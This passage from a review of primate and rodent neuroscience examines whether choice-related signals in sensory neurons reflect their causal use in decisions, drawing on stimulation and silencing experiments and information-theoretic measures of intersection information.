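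On some trials the random frames leaned towards "near" at the beginning, and on others towards the end. Nienborg and Cumming subtracted the average stimulus before "far" answers from the average stimulus before "near" answers to estimate how strongly each moment of the stimulus influenced the answer. The influence shrank over the trial, so the monkeys relied mostly on the early frames.

If choice probability came only from sensory noise entering the decision, it should have shrunk as well, since noise late in the trial would be entering a decision that late evidence barely affected. Instead, average choice probability rose for about half a second and then stayed level. (This average covers the 57 neurons, out of 76, whose choice probability was above 0.5.)

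Two other findings support the same conclusion. When the monkeys were offered a larger reward, they performed better and the stimulus influenced their answers more. In a feedforward account, this should raise choice probability, but it fell. The neurons' responses also grew by a constant factor before their preferred choice, about 16 percent on average, as they do when an animal attends to a feature. Nienborg and Cumming calculated that the firing properties of cortical neurons could explain only part of this increase. They suggest that the monkey often starts a trial expecting "near" or "far", and that this expectation boosts the responses of the matching neurons. A larger reward makes the monkey rely more on the stimulus, so the expectation matters less and choice probability drops.

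They also concede that neurons with no influence on the decision might produce these patterns if they shared noise, in a complicated enough way, with neurons that do influence it. The results are therefore evidence against a purely feedforward account, but they do not show that V2 has no effect on the choice. Macke and Nienborg describe models in which sensory neurons drive the decision and also receive feedback from it as it forms. In these models, a choice probability averaged over the whole trial reflects both the neurons' effect on the decision and the decision's effect on the neurons.

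In Goris (2016), two monkeys performed well at fine orientation judgements during recordings from V1 and V2. Only one monkey's neurons had a choice signal. It appeared late in the trial, and when a neuron fired more, the monkey was less likely to choose that neuron's preferred orientation. A simple feedforward account predicts the opposite, and it doesn't explain why the choice signal would differ between two monkeys that both performed well.

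### Separating the stimulus from the choice

The sign of a choice signal is useful evidence, but the usual way of calculating choice probability can hide it. A neuron that receives feedback about the choice but no information about the stimulus might fire about 20 spikes before "right" and 10 before "left". The monkey nearly always answers correctly when the stimulus is clear, so the neuron averages almost 20 spikes for clear rightward stimuli and close to 10 for clear leftward ones. It therefore appears to prefer rightward stimuli, so the experimenter counts "right" as its preferred choice, and its choice probability must be above 0.5. If the feedback had favoured "left", the neuron would have appeared to prefer leftward stimuli, and its choice probability would again have been above 0.5.

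Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, avoided this by estimating both influences together. Their monkeys judged heading by vision or by balance. For each neuron they fitted

firing rate = β₁ × heading + β₂ × choice + constant

where choice is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left". Headings close to straight ahead make this possible, because the same heading leads sometimes to one answer and sometimes to the other. From the fit they calculated two *partial correlations*: how firing varies with heading when the choice is accounted for, and how it varies with the choice when heading is accounted for.

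They applied this to neurons in MSTd and in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), a parietal region that also responds to heading. Neurons in the two areas look similarly tuned when plotted in the usual way, but MSTd tuning mostly reflected the heading, while VIP tuning mostly reflected the choice. Some VIP neurons that seemed to prefer rightward headings actually fired more for leftward ones, because a strong preference for "right" choices had reversed the tuning curve. *Dynamics of heading and choice related signals* (2021) reports a more even balance in a third area, the parieto-insular vestibular cortex, where heading and choice signals tend to have opposite signs for part of the trial.

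In a simple feedforward scheme, a neuron that prefers rightward headings should also fire more before "right" choices. Zaidel and colleagues tested for this in eight sets of data, covering both areas, both senses and two rounds of recording. Only one set showed a significant tendency for the signs of the heading preference and the choice signal to agree. The team concludes that at least some of the choice signal comes from later stages of the brain. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, however, neurons that the readout didn't use acquired a choice signal of the wrong sign through shared noise alone. A mismatch is therefore good evidence of something other than simple feedforward influence, but it doesn't show that the source is feedback.

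### Stimulating neurons

Changing a neuron's activity directly is a way to fill in the second column of the table. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe research on MT that found that damaging the area impairs judgements of motion, that its neurons are sensitive enough to account for the monkey's performance, and that stimulating them electrically changes what the monkey reports.

In the stimulation experiments, a small current through an electrode excited a cluster of MT neurons with similar preferred directions while the monkey watched the dots. The monkey then chose that direction more often, although the dots were no different. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) stimulated MT on half the trials and also measured reaction times. Choices of the neurons' preferred direction became faster and choices of the opposite direction became slower, so the extra spikes seem to have counted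 as evidence for one direction and against the other. This is direct evidence that the monkey uses these neurons to decide, because stimulating them shifted its choices toward the direction they represent.

These experiments established MT's causal role before anyone measured choice probabilities there. The question was therefore whether MT's choice signals reflect only the neurons' effect on the choice, or feedback as well.

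Yu Xuefei and Gu Yong tested whether stimulating a site shifts decisions towards its preferred heading or its preferred choice (Institute of Neuroscience, *New Insights into Decoding Mechanisms of Sensory Signals*, 2018). They recorded from MT, MST and VIP while monkeys judged heading from visual motion, and used partial correlations to separate the two preferences. These agreed at some sites and conflicted at others, where, for example, leftward motion and a "right" choice both raised the firing rate. When they stimulated the same sites, the monkeys' answers shifted towards the site's preferred heading, even where its preferred choice was in the opposite direction. Stimulation had significant effects in MT and MST but not in VIP.

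An experimenter who inferred the readout from choice signals alone would have got the direction wrong at the conflicting sites. The result also weakens the selective-decoding model of MSTd. If the readout always counted opposite cells as evidence for their vestibular heading preference, stimulating them during a visual task should push the monkey's choices away from the cells' visual preference, but it pushed choices toward that preference.

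Macke and Nienborg list the assumptions behind this conclusion. Yu and Gu tested only the visual condition, so they inferred from the sign of the choice signal that the conflicting sites contained opposite cells. The conclusion also requires that electrical stimulation resembles natural activity closely enough and that the current affected roughly the neurons they had recorded. Still, the results from the three areas suggest that a choice signal predicts the effect of stimulation poorly, even in areas that influence the decision.

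### Silencing MT and LIP

Stimulation adds an artificial signal, and the current can also excite areas connected to the target. Silencing tests whether the animal can perform the task without an area. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested MT and LIP this way in the same two monkeys, using a version of the motion-direction task.

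Neurons in both areas responded to the motion in the usual ways. Mean choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so by this measure LIP activity was much more strongly related to the choice.

Next they injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons firing but spares the fibres that pass through the area. They chose sites where they had found the most typical MT or LIP neurons, and in every session they used an array of electrodes a millimetre away to confirm that the cells had stopped firing.

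| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

After silencing MT, Katz and colleagues moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons didn't cover. Performance recovered within the same session, so the monkeys weren't simply drowsy or distracted. Silencing LIP produced no detectable bias towards either target, and it didn't change how much the monkeys relied on early or late motion.

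A failed injection would also produce no effect, so every session included a second task. Two targets flashed, and after a delay the monkey could look to the remembered position of either one for a reward. When LIP was silenced on one side of the brain, the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side of space about 9 percent less often, and their eye movements to that side were slightly less accurate. This showed that the drug was affecting behaviour, though not the judgement of motion.

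Katz and colleagues checked whether other areas had taken over from the silenced LIP, and found no signs of recovery within or across sessions. They also put both targets on the side of space that the silenced LIP represents, to reduce any help from the other hemisphere, and performance still didn't clearly change. They concluded that LIP's decision signals are probably not critical for computing this kind of decision and may reflect feedback or a by-product of long training. They did not rule out that LIP normally contributes alongside other areas that can make the decision without it.

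Earlier stimulation results make it less likely that LIP has no influence at all on the decision. Hanks (2006) reports that stimulating LIP affected both the monkeys' choices and how long they took to choose, though the effect on choices was small. Katz and colleagues reply that current can spread to connected areas, and that several explanations besides evidence accumulation would fit these effects.

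### When the effect wears off

Suppose the toy network had two copies of unit A and its readout averaged them. If one copy fell silent and the readout quickly doubled the weight on the other, the output would stay the same, even though both copies had been in use. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, 2022) suspected that something similar had happened in LIP. They mapped how far the relevant neurons extended, silenced a volume about 1.5 times as large as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked the monkeys' performance from the first trials onwards.

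Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of a pair of targets had appeared first. The researchers silenced LIP with muscimol in three of the monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to make LIP neurons sensitive to a drug that silenced them. In the first hundred trials of the first session, all four monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear bias, they were initially correct on about 60 percent of trials when the evidence favoured that target, compared with 80 to 100 percent when it favoured the other.

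The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout, so the rest of the brain must have adapted. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that an area can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it, and that a null result from silencing does not rule out a causal role.

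An earlier experiment in MT showed compensation on an even shorter time scale. Suppressing small groups of MT neurons with light affected the monkeys' choices when the stimulus was brief, but had little effect when both the stimulus and the suppression lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds.

This doesn't fully settle the dispute about LIP. The consistent effect in the four monkeys was a bias, while changes in sensitivity varied between animals. Silencing LIP on one side can make an animal neglect the opposite side of space, and a monkey that neglects a target will choose it less often even if its judgement of motion is intact. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that losing evidence signals on one side should mainly produce a bias, since the other LIP still represents the evidence for both answers. They also found that two of the monkeys still neglected treats on the affected side at the end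 of the experiment, when the bias in the decision task had worn off. The recovery was therefore specific to the task, but the initial bias could still have come from neglect that the monkeys later learned to correct for.

They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display may have discouraged monkeys from accumulating evidence. But Katz and colleagues had also found no disruption with the standard moving dots, so the size of the silenced region seems the better explanation for the difference.

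Part of the problem is that animals in most LIP experiments answer with eye movements. When a monkey reports rightward motion by looking right, evaluating the motion and planning the movement are hard to separate. Yang Zhou and David Freedman separated them by having monkeys report the direction of motion by looking at a coloured spot, green for one direction and red for the opposite one. The University of Chicago's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness is crucial to decision making* reports their 2019 finding that silencing LIP with a drug impaired these judgements until the drug wore off. Freedman argues that LIP matters more for making sense of what the animal sees than for choosing where it looks next.

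This could reconcile some of the findings. Katz and colleagues had placed a target, not the moving dots, in the part of space that the silenced neurons covered, and they described the reverse arrangement as an important test still to be done. The two roles probably also interact. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* reports that, in a similar task with coloured targets, LIP neurons' responses to the motion already depended on which eye movement the monkey was about to make. LIP may therefore help evaluate the stimulus, while much of its activity reflects a choice being formed elsewhere.

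### What a change in behaviour can hide

Silencing can also mislead when it does have an effect. In *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026) had mice report touches and silenced the primary somatosensory cortex, the first cortical area to process touch. Silencing it on the side that processes the stimulus made the mice report fewer touches, which looks like a loss of information. But silencing the other side made them report more touches, even when there had been none. Both effects were shifts in the mice's willingness to report a touch, with no change in sensitivity.

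The effects of silencing the cortex disappeared after damage to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the cortex. Choice-related activity in the colliculus remained strong while the cortex was silent. Nam and colleagues conclude that silencing altered the choice signals in the colliculus, and that this change explains the behaviour better than the loss of the cortex's information about touch. The impairment alone would have suggested that the decision relied on that information.

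The same intervention can have opposite effects in the same task, depending on the animal's strategy. *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from mice accumulating sensory evidence for a left or right choice, including experiments that silenced dozens of cortical locations in 54 animals. A statistical model sorted the trials into one engaged strategy, in which the mouse followed the evidence, and two disengaged strategies, in which it mostly favoured one side. Silencing tended to increase side bias when the mouse was engaged and to reduce it when the mouse was disengaged. In the engaged state, silencing frontal cortex had the largest effects.

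Averaging over strategies could hide almost all of the effect of silencing a brain area. If silencing raises side bias by 10 percentage points on half the trials and lowers it by 10 on the other half, the average effect is zero, though the area affects behaviour on every trial. Differences in strategy might explain some of the conflicting results between laboratories, which train their animals differently and use different tasks, but nobody has shown that they explain the disagreement over LIP.

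### Choice signals in silenced cortex

Silencing an area usually leaves nothing to record, because its neurons stop firing. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, avoided this problem by recording *local field potentials*, the voltage fluctuations an electrode picks up from a population of cells. These partly reflect signals arriving from elsewhere, so they continue after muscimol stops the local neurons from firing. If a silenced area still has a choice signal, its own spikes cannot be producing the choice.

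Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots while Hou and colleagues recorded from MT, and two others matched circular or radial patterns while they recorded from V4, a visual area that responds to form. Each of the 14 sessions included trials before and after the injection. As expected, the monkeys became less sensitive to the stimulus when the area was silent. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers chose stimulus levels that gave equal performance before and after the injection.

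They split the field potentials into frequency bands and calculated a choice probability from the power in each band between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

| | Before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| High-gamma (70–150 Hz), MT | 0.509 | 0.499 |
| High-gamma, V4 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| Low-gamma (30–70 Hz), MT | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Low-gamma, V4 | 0.535 | 0.524 |

The effects were small but consistent across the monkeys. The choice signal in the high-gamma band essentially disappeared when the local neurons stopped firing. The low-gamma choice signal stayed above chance in both areas and did not change significantly.

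After silencing, a decoder trained on high-gamma power could still identify the stimulus about as well as before. Its accuracy went from 62.6 to 61.6 percent in V4 and from 56.6 to 51.9 percent in MT, and neither drop was significant. Hou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that silencing mainly blocked the transmission of sensory signals to later areas, rather than removing information about the stimulus. The V4 result is a clear example of an experimenter decoding information from tissue that isn't sending it anywhere. The MT result is much weaker evidence, because the decoder was not far above chance before silencing and barely above it afterwards.

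The low-gamma result is more informative about causation than the other result. The signal that remained must have come from outside the area, either as feedback from areas forming the decision or as noise shared with other sensory areas that do influence it. Hou and colleagues accept both possibilities, so their experiment rules out a local cause but does not distinguish between the feedback and common-input diagrams. They add that feedback can help complete the decision if it is part of a loop.

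They interpret the lost high-gamma signal as feedforward influence on the choice. This is plausible, especially as silencing also impaired the monkeys' performance. But high-gamma power closely follows local firing, so its loss shows only that the signal depended on that firing, not that it started there. A choice signal that reached those neurons as feedback and changed their firing would also have vanished when the firing stopped.

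The slowest band, from 5 to 30 hertz, differed between monkeys and seemed partly to reflect the previous trial. In three of the four monkeys, choice probability was higher after an unrewarded trial, even before the stimulus appeared. Hou and colleagues found that, before silencing, the choice signals emerged after about 101 milliseconds in high-gamma, 110 in low-gamma and 116 in the slowest band, but the differences weren't statistically reliable. In these brief trials, at least, a signal's timing would not have revealed where it came from.

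### Estimating the weight of a whole area

The strength of an area's choice signals and the effect of silencing it can seem contradictory if each is treated as a direct measure of the area's importance. VIP has stronger choice signals than MSTd, but silencing MSTd impairs judgements of heading and silencing VIP does not significantly affect them. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* combines the two measurements to estimate how heavily the brain weights each area.

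Suppose the neurons in MSTd support one estimate of heading, M, and those in VIP another, V. Each is right on average but noisy, with variances ε_M and ε_V. The animal's overall estimate is a weighted sum,

ŝ = a_M M + a_V V

where the weights add up to 1. For now, suppose the two areas share no noise.

For an optimal readout, each neuron's choice correlation should equal the animal's threshold divided by the neuron's own threshold. Let β_M be the factor by which the choice correlations measured in MSTd exceed or fall short of that prediction, and β_V the same for VIP. In this model β_M is the covariance of M with ŝ divided by the variance of ŝ, so it equals a_M ε_M / var(ŝ). Dividing it by the matching expression for VIP removes var(ŝ), and rearranging gives

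a_M / a_V = (β_M / β_V) × (ε_V / ε_M)

Silencing one area at a time gives the missing variances. Silencing MSTd leaves only VIP's estimate, so the square of the animal's threshold equals ε_V. When VIP is silenced instead, it equals ε_M. Finding the weights requires both kinds of experiment, unless the readout is optimal. If the areas share noise, the formula needs an extra term for their covariance, which researchers rarely measure directly.

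For judgements by balance, choice correlations were 1.11 times the optimal prediction in MSTd but 2.37 times in VIP. The study found two opposite explanations for this, depending on the kind of noise in the two areas. The thresholds in the table follow from the study's fitted weights and variances.

| | VIP has too much weight | VIP has almost none |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of MSTd's estimate | 15 | 5 |
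| Variance of VIP's estimate | 45 | 38 |
| Covariance between them | 0 | 10 |
| MSTd's weight divided by VIP's | 0.8 | 14 |
| Threshold with both areas active | 4.1° | 2.4° |
| Threshold with VIP silent | 3.9° | 2.2° |
| Threshold with MSTd silent | 6.7° | 6.2° |

In the first solution, VIP has more than half the weight, although its estimate is much noisier. Silencing it removes some information but also a lot of noise, and the two effects nearly cancel. An area that contributes heavily to every decision can therefore be silenced without measurable loss, even if the brain then does no more than restore the overall scale. In the second solution, VIP barely contributes, and its strong choice signal comes mainly from noise it shares with MSTd. The best readout would then subtract a little of VIP's estimate to cancel some of that noise.

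Both solutions reproduce the pattern of silencing effects, but the second fits the actual thresholds better, because monkeys in this task can discriminate headings about 2° from straight ahead. Both solutions also assume that signals flow only forward. If much of VIP's choice signal is feedback, as Zaidel and colleagues suspect, β_V is too large. In the simple formula without shared noise, doubling β_V doubles the estimate of VIP's weight relative to MSTd's.

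Recording from MSTd while VIP is silent would help decide between the two solutions. The overall estimate would then come from MSTd alone, so β_M would have to become 1. The fitted value of β_M is 0.44 in the first solution, so the choice correlations in MSTd should more than double. In the second solution it is 1.1, so they should hardly change.

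## How much stimulus information reaches the choice?

Choice probability and partial correlations describe a neuron's relation to the stimulus and to the choice separately. A neuron can be strongly related to both and still add nothing to the animal's accuracy, because the part of its activity that carries information about the stimulus may not be the part that correlates with the choice. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) therefore propose a narrower definition of "neural code". A feature of neural activity, such as spike count or spike time, belongs to the code only if it carries information about the stimulus and the animal uses that same information to choose. They call this overlap *intersection information*.

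### Two boundaries in a plane

Suppose an animal must go left for a green stimulus and right for a blue one. On each trial, an experimenter records the times at which two neurons first spike, r₁ and r₂, and plots them as a dot, with r₁ on the horizontal axis and r₂ on the vertical. Both neurons fire earlier for green, so the green trials gather at the lower left and the blue ones at the upper right. The line that best separates the two groups is the *sensory boundary*. It runs from upper left to lower right, and r₁ + r₂ is constant along it.

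The *decision boundary* is the line that best separates the trials on which the animal went left from those on which it went right. If the brain reads these spike times as well as possible, the decision boundary coincides with the sensory boundary. But later neurons may have no signal marking when the stimulus appeared, and then they can only compare the two spike times. In that case the choice depends on r₁ − r₂, and the decision boundary crosses the sensory boundary at right angles. The spike times still carry the stimulus and still predict the choice, but the animal does no better than guessing. If later neurons read only r₁, the decision boundary is vertical, and some of the stimulus information reaches the choice.

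### Two bits that never meet

The perpendicular case is easier to see without noise. Let the stimulus S be 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin flip, and let the response R hold two bits. The first bit copies S. The second is another fair coin flip, and the choice C copies it.

| Stimulus | Response | Choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 01 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | yes |

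The *mutual information* between two variables, written I(S:R) for the stimulus and response, is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Here I(S:R) and I(R:C), where C is the choice, are both 1 bit, the most either could be. But the four rows are equally likely, so the animal is right half the time and I(S:C) is 0. Holding the stimulus fixed doesn't reveal that the choice carries no stimulus information, because the response's second bit still predicts the choice perfectly.

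Looking at both relations on the same trial does expose it. Panzeri and colleagues decode the stimulus from the response and measure the fraction of trials on which the decoded stimulus and the animal's choice are both correct. They compare this with the chance level, the product of the two separate accuracies, which is the fraction expected if the two were independent. In the two-bit example, the decoder is always right and the animal is right half the time, so both are right on 50 percent of trials, which is the chance level. If a decoder is right on 80 percent of trials and an animal on 75 percent, the chance level is 60 percent. If both were right on 68 percent of trials, the animal would be right on 85 percent of the trials that the decoder got right and on only 35 percent of the others.

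An older method compares how the animal's accuracy and the decoder's accuracy fall as the stimulus gets harder. Panzeri and colleagues show that these curves can match even if the animal ignores the stimulus information in the recorded features. Suppose the animal's choice in the green-and-blue task depends on r₁ − r₂ and on the neurons' total spike count, which differs between green and blue. Harder stimuli make both the spike times and the count less informative about colour, so both curves fall together. Only single trials reveal that the animal ignores the stimulus information in the spike times, because it is no more likely than usual to be wrong when they point to the wrong colour.

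### Measuring the overlap in bits

The joint count depends on the experimenter's decoder, which may work quite differently from the brain. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, define intersection information without a decoder, as the part of the stimulus information in a response that also informs the choice. The definition builds on *shared information*. SI(C:{S;R}) is the information about the choice that you could get from either the stimulus or the response. To find it, consider every joint distribution that preserves how S goes with C and how R goes with C, but lets S and R be related in any way that is compatible with this. The shared information is the largest value among them of

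I(S:R) − I(S:R|C)

where I(S:R|C) is the information that S and R have about each other once C is known.

This can't serve as the measure by itself, because two unrelated variables can share information about a third. Imagine a mouse that licks only when a light is on and it is thirsty, each of which happens half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether the light is on gives 0.31 bits about whether the mouse will lick. Knowing whether it is thirsty gives 0.31 bits too, and the formula counts all of this as shared. A neuron that signals only thirst would get credit for stimulus information it doesn't have. Pica and colleagues therefore also calculate the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share, and take the smaller of the two:

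I_II(S;R;C) = min{ SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C}) }

The thirst neuron carries nothing about the light, so its second term is zero, and so is its intersection information.

Both terms are zero in the two-bit example. The quantity being maximised equals I(S:C) − I(S:C|R), so it can't exceed I(S:C). Stimulus and choice are independent in the example, and every distribution in the search preserves that, so the first term is zero. The second term is zero by the same bound. In general, intersection information can't exceed the stimulus information in the response, the choice information in the response, or the information that the choices carry about the stimulus.

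### Spike timing in rats

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain uses the millisecond timing of spikes or only their number. Pica and colleagues applied their measure to 299 neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex of rats, which felt a surface with their whiskers and turned left or right to report its texture. For each trial they calculated a rate score, in which every spike counted equally, and a timing score, in which a spike's weight depended on when it occurred. They designed the timing score to be almost uncorrelated with the rate score. The rats chose correctly on 76.9 percent of trials. The table gives averages per neuron in thousandths of a bit.

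| | Timing | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus information | 9 | 8.5 |
| Choice information | 16 | 3 |
| Intersection information | 7 | 3 |

The timing and rate scores carry about the same amount of stimulus information, but the intersection is more than twice as large for timing. Pica and colleagues conclude that about 80 percent of the texture information in spike timing influences the choice, compared with about 30 percent of the information in spike rate.

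A neuron that the rat doesn't use could also produce a figure close to 30 percent. Suppose a neuron responds to the texture, but nothing downstream uses its signal and it shares no noise with the neurons the rat does use. Its responses will still match the rat's choices more often than not, because both follow the texture. By Pica and colleagues' definition, its intersection information then equals its choice information. If there are two equally common textures and the neuron's signal is weak, this is about (2p − 1)² of its stimulus information, where p is the rat's accuracy. With p at 0.769, that is 29 percent.

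So the values in the rate column, including the match between choice and intersection information, are roughly what you would expect if the rat ignored spike counts, though they don't show that it does. The timing column is harder to explain this way. If the rat ignored spike timing, a signal of that strength would have about 2.6 thousandths of a bit of intersection information, but the measured value is 7 thousandths.

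### Hidden causes, short recordings and rival definitions

Something other than readout could still have produced the timing result. Pica and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish a response that passes information to the choice from one that only correlates with such responses. Feedback is the extreme case. A neuron that copies the choice after the animal has made it carries all the stimulus information in the choice, so it gets the highest possible score, about 0.22 bits at the rats' accuracy. In the toy network, when the output feeds back into unit B, the unit has no intersection information about b but a full bit about a, the variable that determines the output, even though the readout gives the unit a weight of zero.

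The joint count does better on one of these problems, because its chance level already includes the agreement expected when the decoder and the animal both follow the stimulus. An ignored neuron with private noise therefore scores no higher than chance. Feedback or shared noise can still raise an ignored neuron's score, and the joint count can also miss a code that the animal uses. If the response identifies the stimulus perfectly, the decoder is right on every trial, so the joint count equals the animal's accuracy whether or not the animal reads the response.

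Estimates in bits also need a lot of data, because in a short recording two unrelated variables will seem to share some information by chance. With two stimuli, four levels of response and 100 trials, this spurious information averages about 0.02 bits, roughly three times the intersection that Pica and colleagues found for timing. They correct for it by extrapolating from the recorded number of trials to an unlimited number. Comparing two codes with the same number of levels is safer than relying on either absolute value, because the two errors should be similar.

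Different definitions of shared information can also give different results for the same data. Suppose the thirsty mouse hears a high or low tone on each trial and ignores it, and a recorded neural response carries both the tone and the mouse's thirst. The response has one bit of stimulus information (the tone) and 0.31 bits of choice information (from thirst). None of the stimulus information affects the choice, so the intersection should be zero, as it is under Pica and colleagues' definition. Williams and Beer's 2010 definition would give 0.31 bits, because it measures how much two sources reveal about each value of a variable, regardless of whether they reveal the same thing. This example favours the newer definition, but it also shows that a figure in bits can depend on the definition used as well as on the brain.

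### Imposing a pattern

The interventional version of the measure removes the hidden causes. The experimenter first records natural responses and finds the sensory boundary. On later trials, they write chosen values of r₁ and r₂ into the neurons and record the animal's choice. A decoder would assign a stimulus to each imposed pattern based on which side of the sensory boundary it falls. Interventional intersection information is the fraction of these trials on which the animal chooses as if that stimulus had appeared, again compared with chance.

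In the two-bit example, the experimenter would write 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. The choice would follow the second bit and match the first bit half the time, so the score would be at chance. Writing values into unit A of the toy network would give a match on every trial. The experimenter sets the values, so any relation between them and the choice must come from the neurons' effect on the choice. Silencing a whole area is a cruder test because it doesn't write in a stimulus, and its effect may be a change in the animal's willingness to respond, as Nam and colleagues found in mice.

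Panzeri and colleagues add two conditions. The experimenter should weight each result by how often the imposed pattern occurs naturally during the task, because a pattern might drive behaviour strongly but almost never occur. The experimenter also needs to do more than train an animal to detect artificial stimulation, because that shows what the readout can detect but gives little evidence of what it uses when a real stimulus arrives.

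A 2013 experiment by O'Connor and colleagues came close to the full design. Mice used their whiskers to sense where a pole was, and both the rate and the timing of spikes in touch cortex carried information about the pole and the choice. When the researchers used light to activate neurons in layer 4 (the main input layer of this cortex) as the whiskers moved, the mice responded as if they had touched a pole that wasn't there. Giving the artificial spikes informative timing relative to the whisker movement didn't make the illusion stronger. For this task, then, the timing information seems to add nothing to the rate.

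The rats' texture task would need a finer intervention than a broad flash of light. Neighbouring neurons differed in how their spike timing depended on the texture, and the flash makes them all fire together. If the flash had no effect on the rats' answers, that could be because it erased the differences that carry information about the texture.

### Stimulus neurons and decision neurons

Newer optical methods can stimulate selected neurons within a patch of cortex. In 2022, neuroscientists used them in mice that were discriminating textures. They first imaged individual neurons in layer 2/3, near the surface of the primary somatosensory cortex, and found two small, distinct groups mixed in the same tissue. One group, the stimulus neurons, carried information about the texture regardless of what the mouse did next. The other group, the decision neurons, carried information about the choice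 regardless of the texture. The decision neurons' all-or-nothing responses developed as the mice learned the task, and these neurons gave no clear decision signal on trials when a mouse failed to respond.

When the researchers stimulated decision neurons during the task, the mice performed better. The researchers conclude that these neurons have a causal role in the decision and that this cortex is not purely sensory.

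This is good evidence that stimulating the neurons affects behaviour, but the intersection framework doesn't easily explain it. Panzeri and colleagues argue that a feature with choice information and no stimulus information can't improve performance by itself. Pushing a mouse towards one answer should improve its accuracy on one texture and reduce it on the other. Overall accuracy could still rise if the stimulation offset a preference the mouse already had, reduced the number of missed trials, or strengthened whatever response the texture had already started. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would need to check whether stimulation made the neurons' preferred choice more common for both textures.

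A later experiment from the same laboratory gives another reason for caution. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* (2024), Gauld, Packer and colleagues had mice judge which side's whiskers had moved more. About 14 percent of layer 2/3 neurons preferred touch on the opposite side of the body, 14 percent preferred the same side, and 72 percent had no reliable preference. Choice probability was at chance in all three groups.

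Gauld and colleagues then aimed a laser at 30 neurons at a time, about 19 of which responded. This biased the mice's answers, and the bias grew with the number of neurons activated. But most of the effect came from neurons that carried no information about the stimulus or the response during normal trials. In mouse visual cortex, too, stimulating the most informative neurons has been no more effective than stimulating random ones. The best predictor of a group's effect on behaviour was its effect on the surrounding network. If almost any extra activity can shift a decision, a shift after stimulating decision neurons doesn't show that the mouse normally uses what they encode.

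However, the comparison between neurons with opposite preferences was a weak test. Few neurons responded strongly to both touch and the laser, so the two sets of targets that Gauld and colleagues chose for their opposite preferences differed only slightly.

### Stimulus and choice directions

With many neurons recorded at once, each trial is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the two boundaries become two directions. Average activity moves in one direction when the stimulus changes, and in the other when the choice changes but the stimulus doesn't. For the best linear readout, choice correlations are proportional to the neurons' sensitivity, so the two directions should be the same, and any combination of neurons that is insensitive to the stimulus should have a choice probability of exactly 0.5.

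Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*, tested this in three monkeys. On each trial the monkey watched seven short pulses of motion, each with its own strength and direction, and reported the overall direction. The researchers used four shared factors to summarise the activity of each group of up to 21 simultaneously recorded neurons. They then rotated the factors so that the first captured as much of the stimulus effect as possible, which was over 90 percent in all but one session.

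They then calculated choice probabilities on hard trials, after subtracting the activity that the motion pulses explained. The choice probability was 0.546 for the stimulus direction, 0.591 for the other three directions combined, and 0.621 for all four. Combining directions could inflate the figure by giving the decoder more chances to fit noise, but the researchers tested it on trials they hadn't used for fitting, and a simulation showed no inflation. More of MT's choice signal therefore lies outside the stimulus direction than along it.

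A readout that uses MT poorly could cause this by letting irrelevant noise into the decision. Feedback could also cause it, and Zhao and colleagues favour that explanation for much the same reason as Nienborg and Cumming did in V2. Early motion strongly influenced the answers, but most of the choice signal outside the stimulus direction built up late and peaked at about the time the motion ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback carries information about the decision to MT without corrupting the motion information there, which might help the animal learn. A smaller part of the signal was present throughout the motion, though, and they think it could reflect a bias that varies from trial to trial.

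The separation is even clearer in mouse touch cortex. In *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III*, Gardères, Le Gal and colleagues (2024) had mice compare the vibration frequencies of two neighbouring whiskers. Each whisker has its own column of cortex, and partly silencing one column with light made its whisker seem to vibrate more slowly. This shifted the point at which the mice judged the two frequencies equal by 13 hertz for one whisker and 26 hertz for the other, which is strong evidence that the mice use the columns' activity to compare the whiskers.

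But the stimulus and choice directions were perpendicular. When the choice changed, activity in layer 2/3 moved at 90.2 degrees to the stimulus direction on trials where one whisker vibrated faster, and at 90.0 degrees where the other did. The activity also distinguished the stimuli more reliably than the mice did, and no less accurately on the trials they got wrong. Gardères and colleagues conclude that the mice's errors arise in later areas, although recordings from other layers might have shown something different. If they are right, the joint count would be close to chance in these columns, even though silencing either column changes the mouse's decision.

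## Does decoding a brain scan show what the brain uses?

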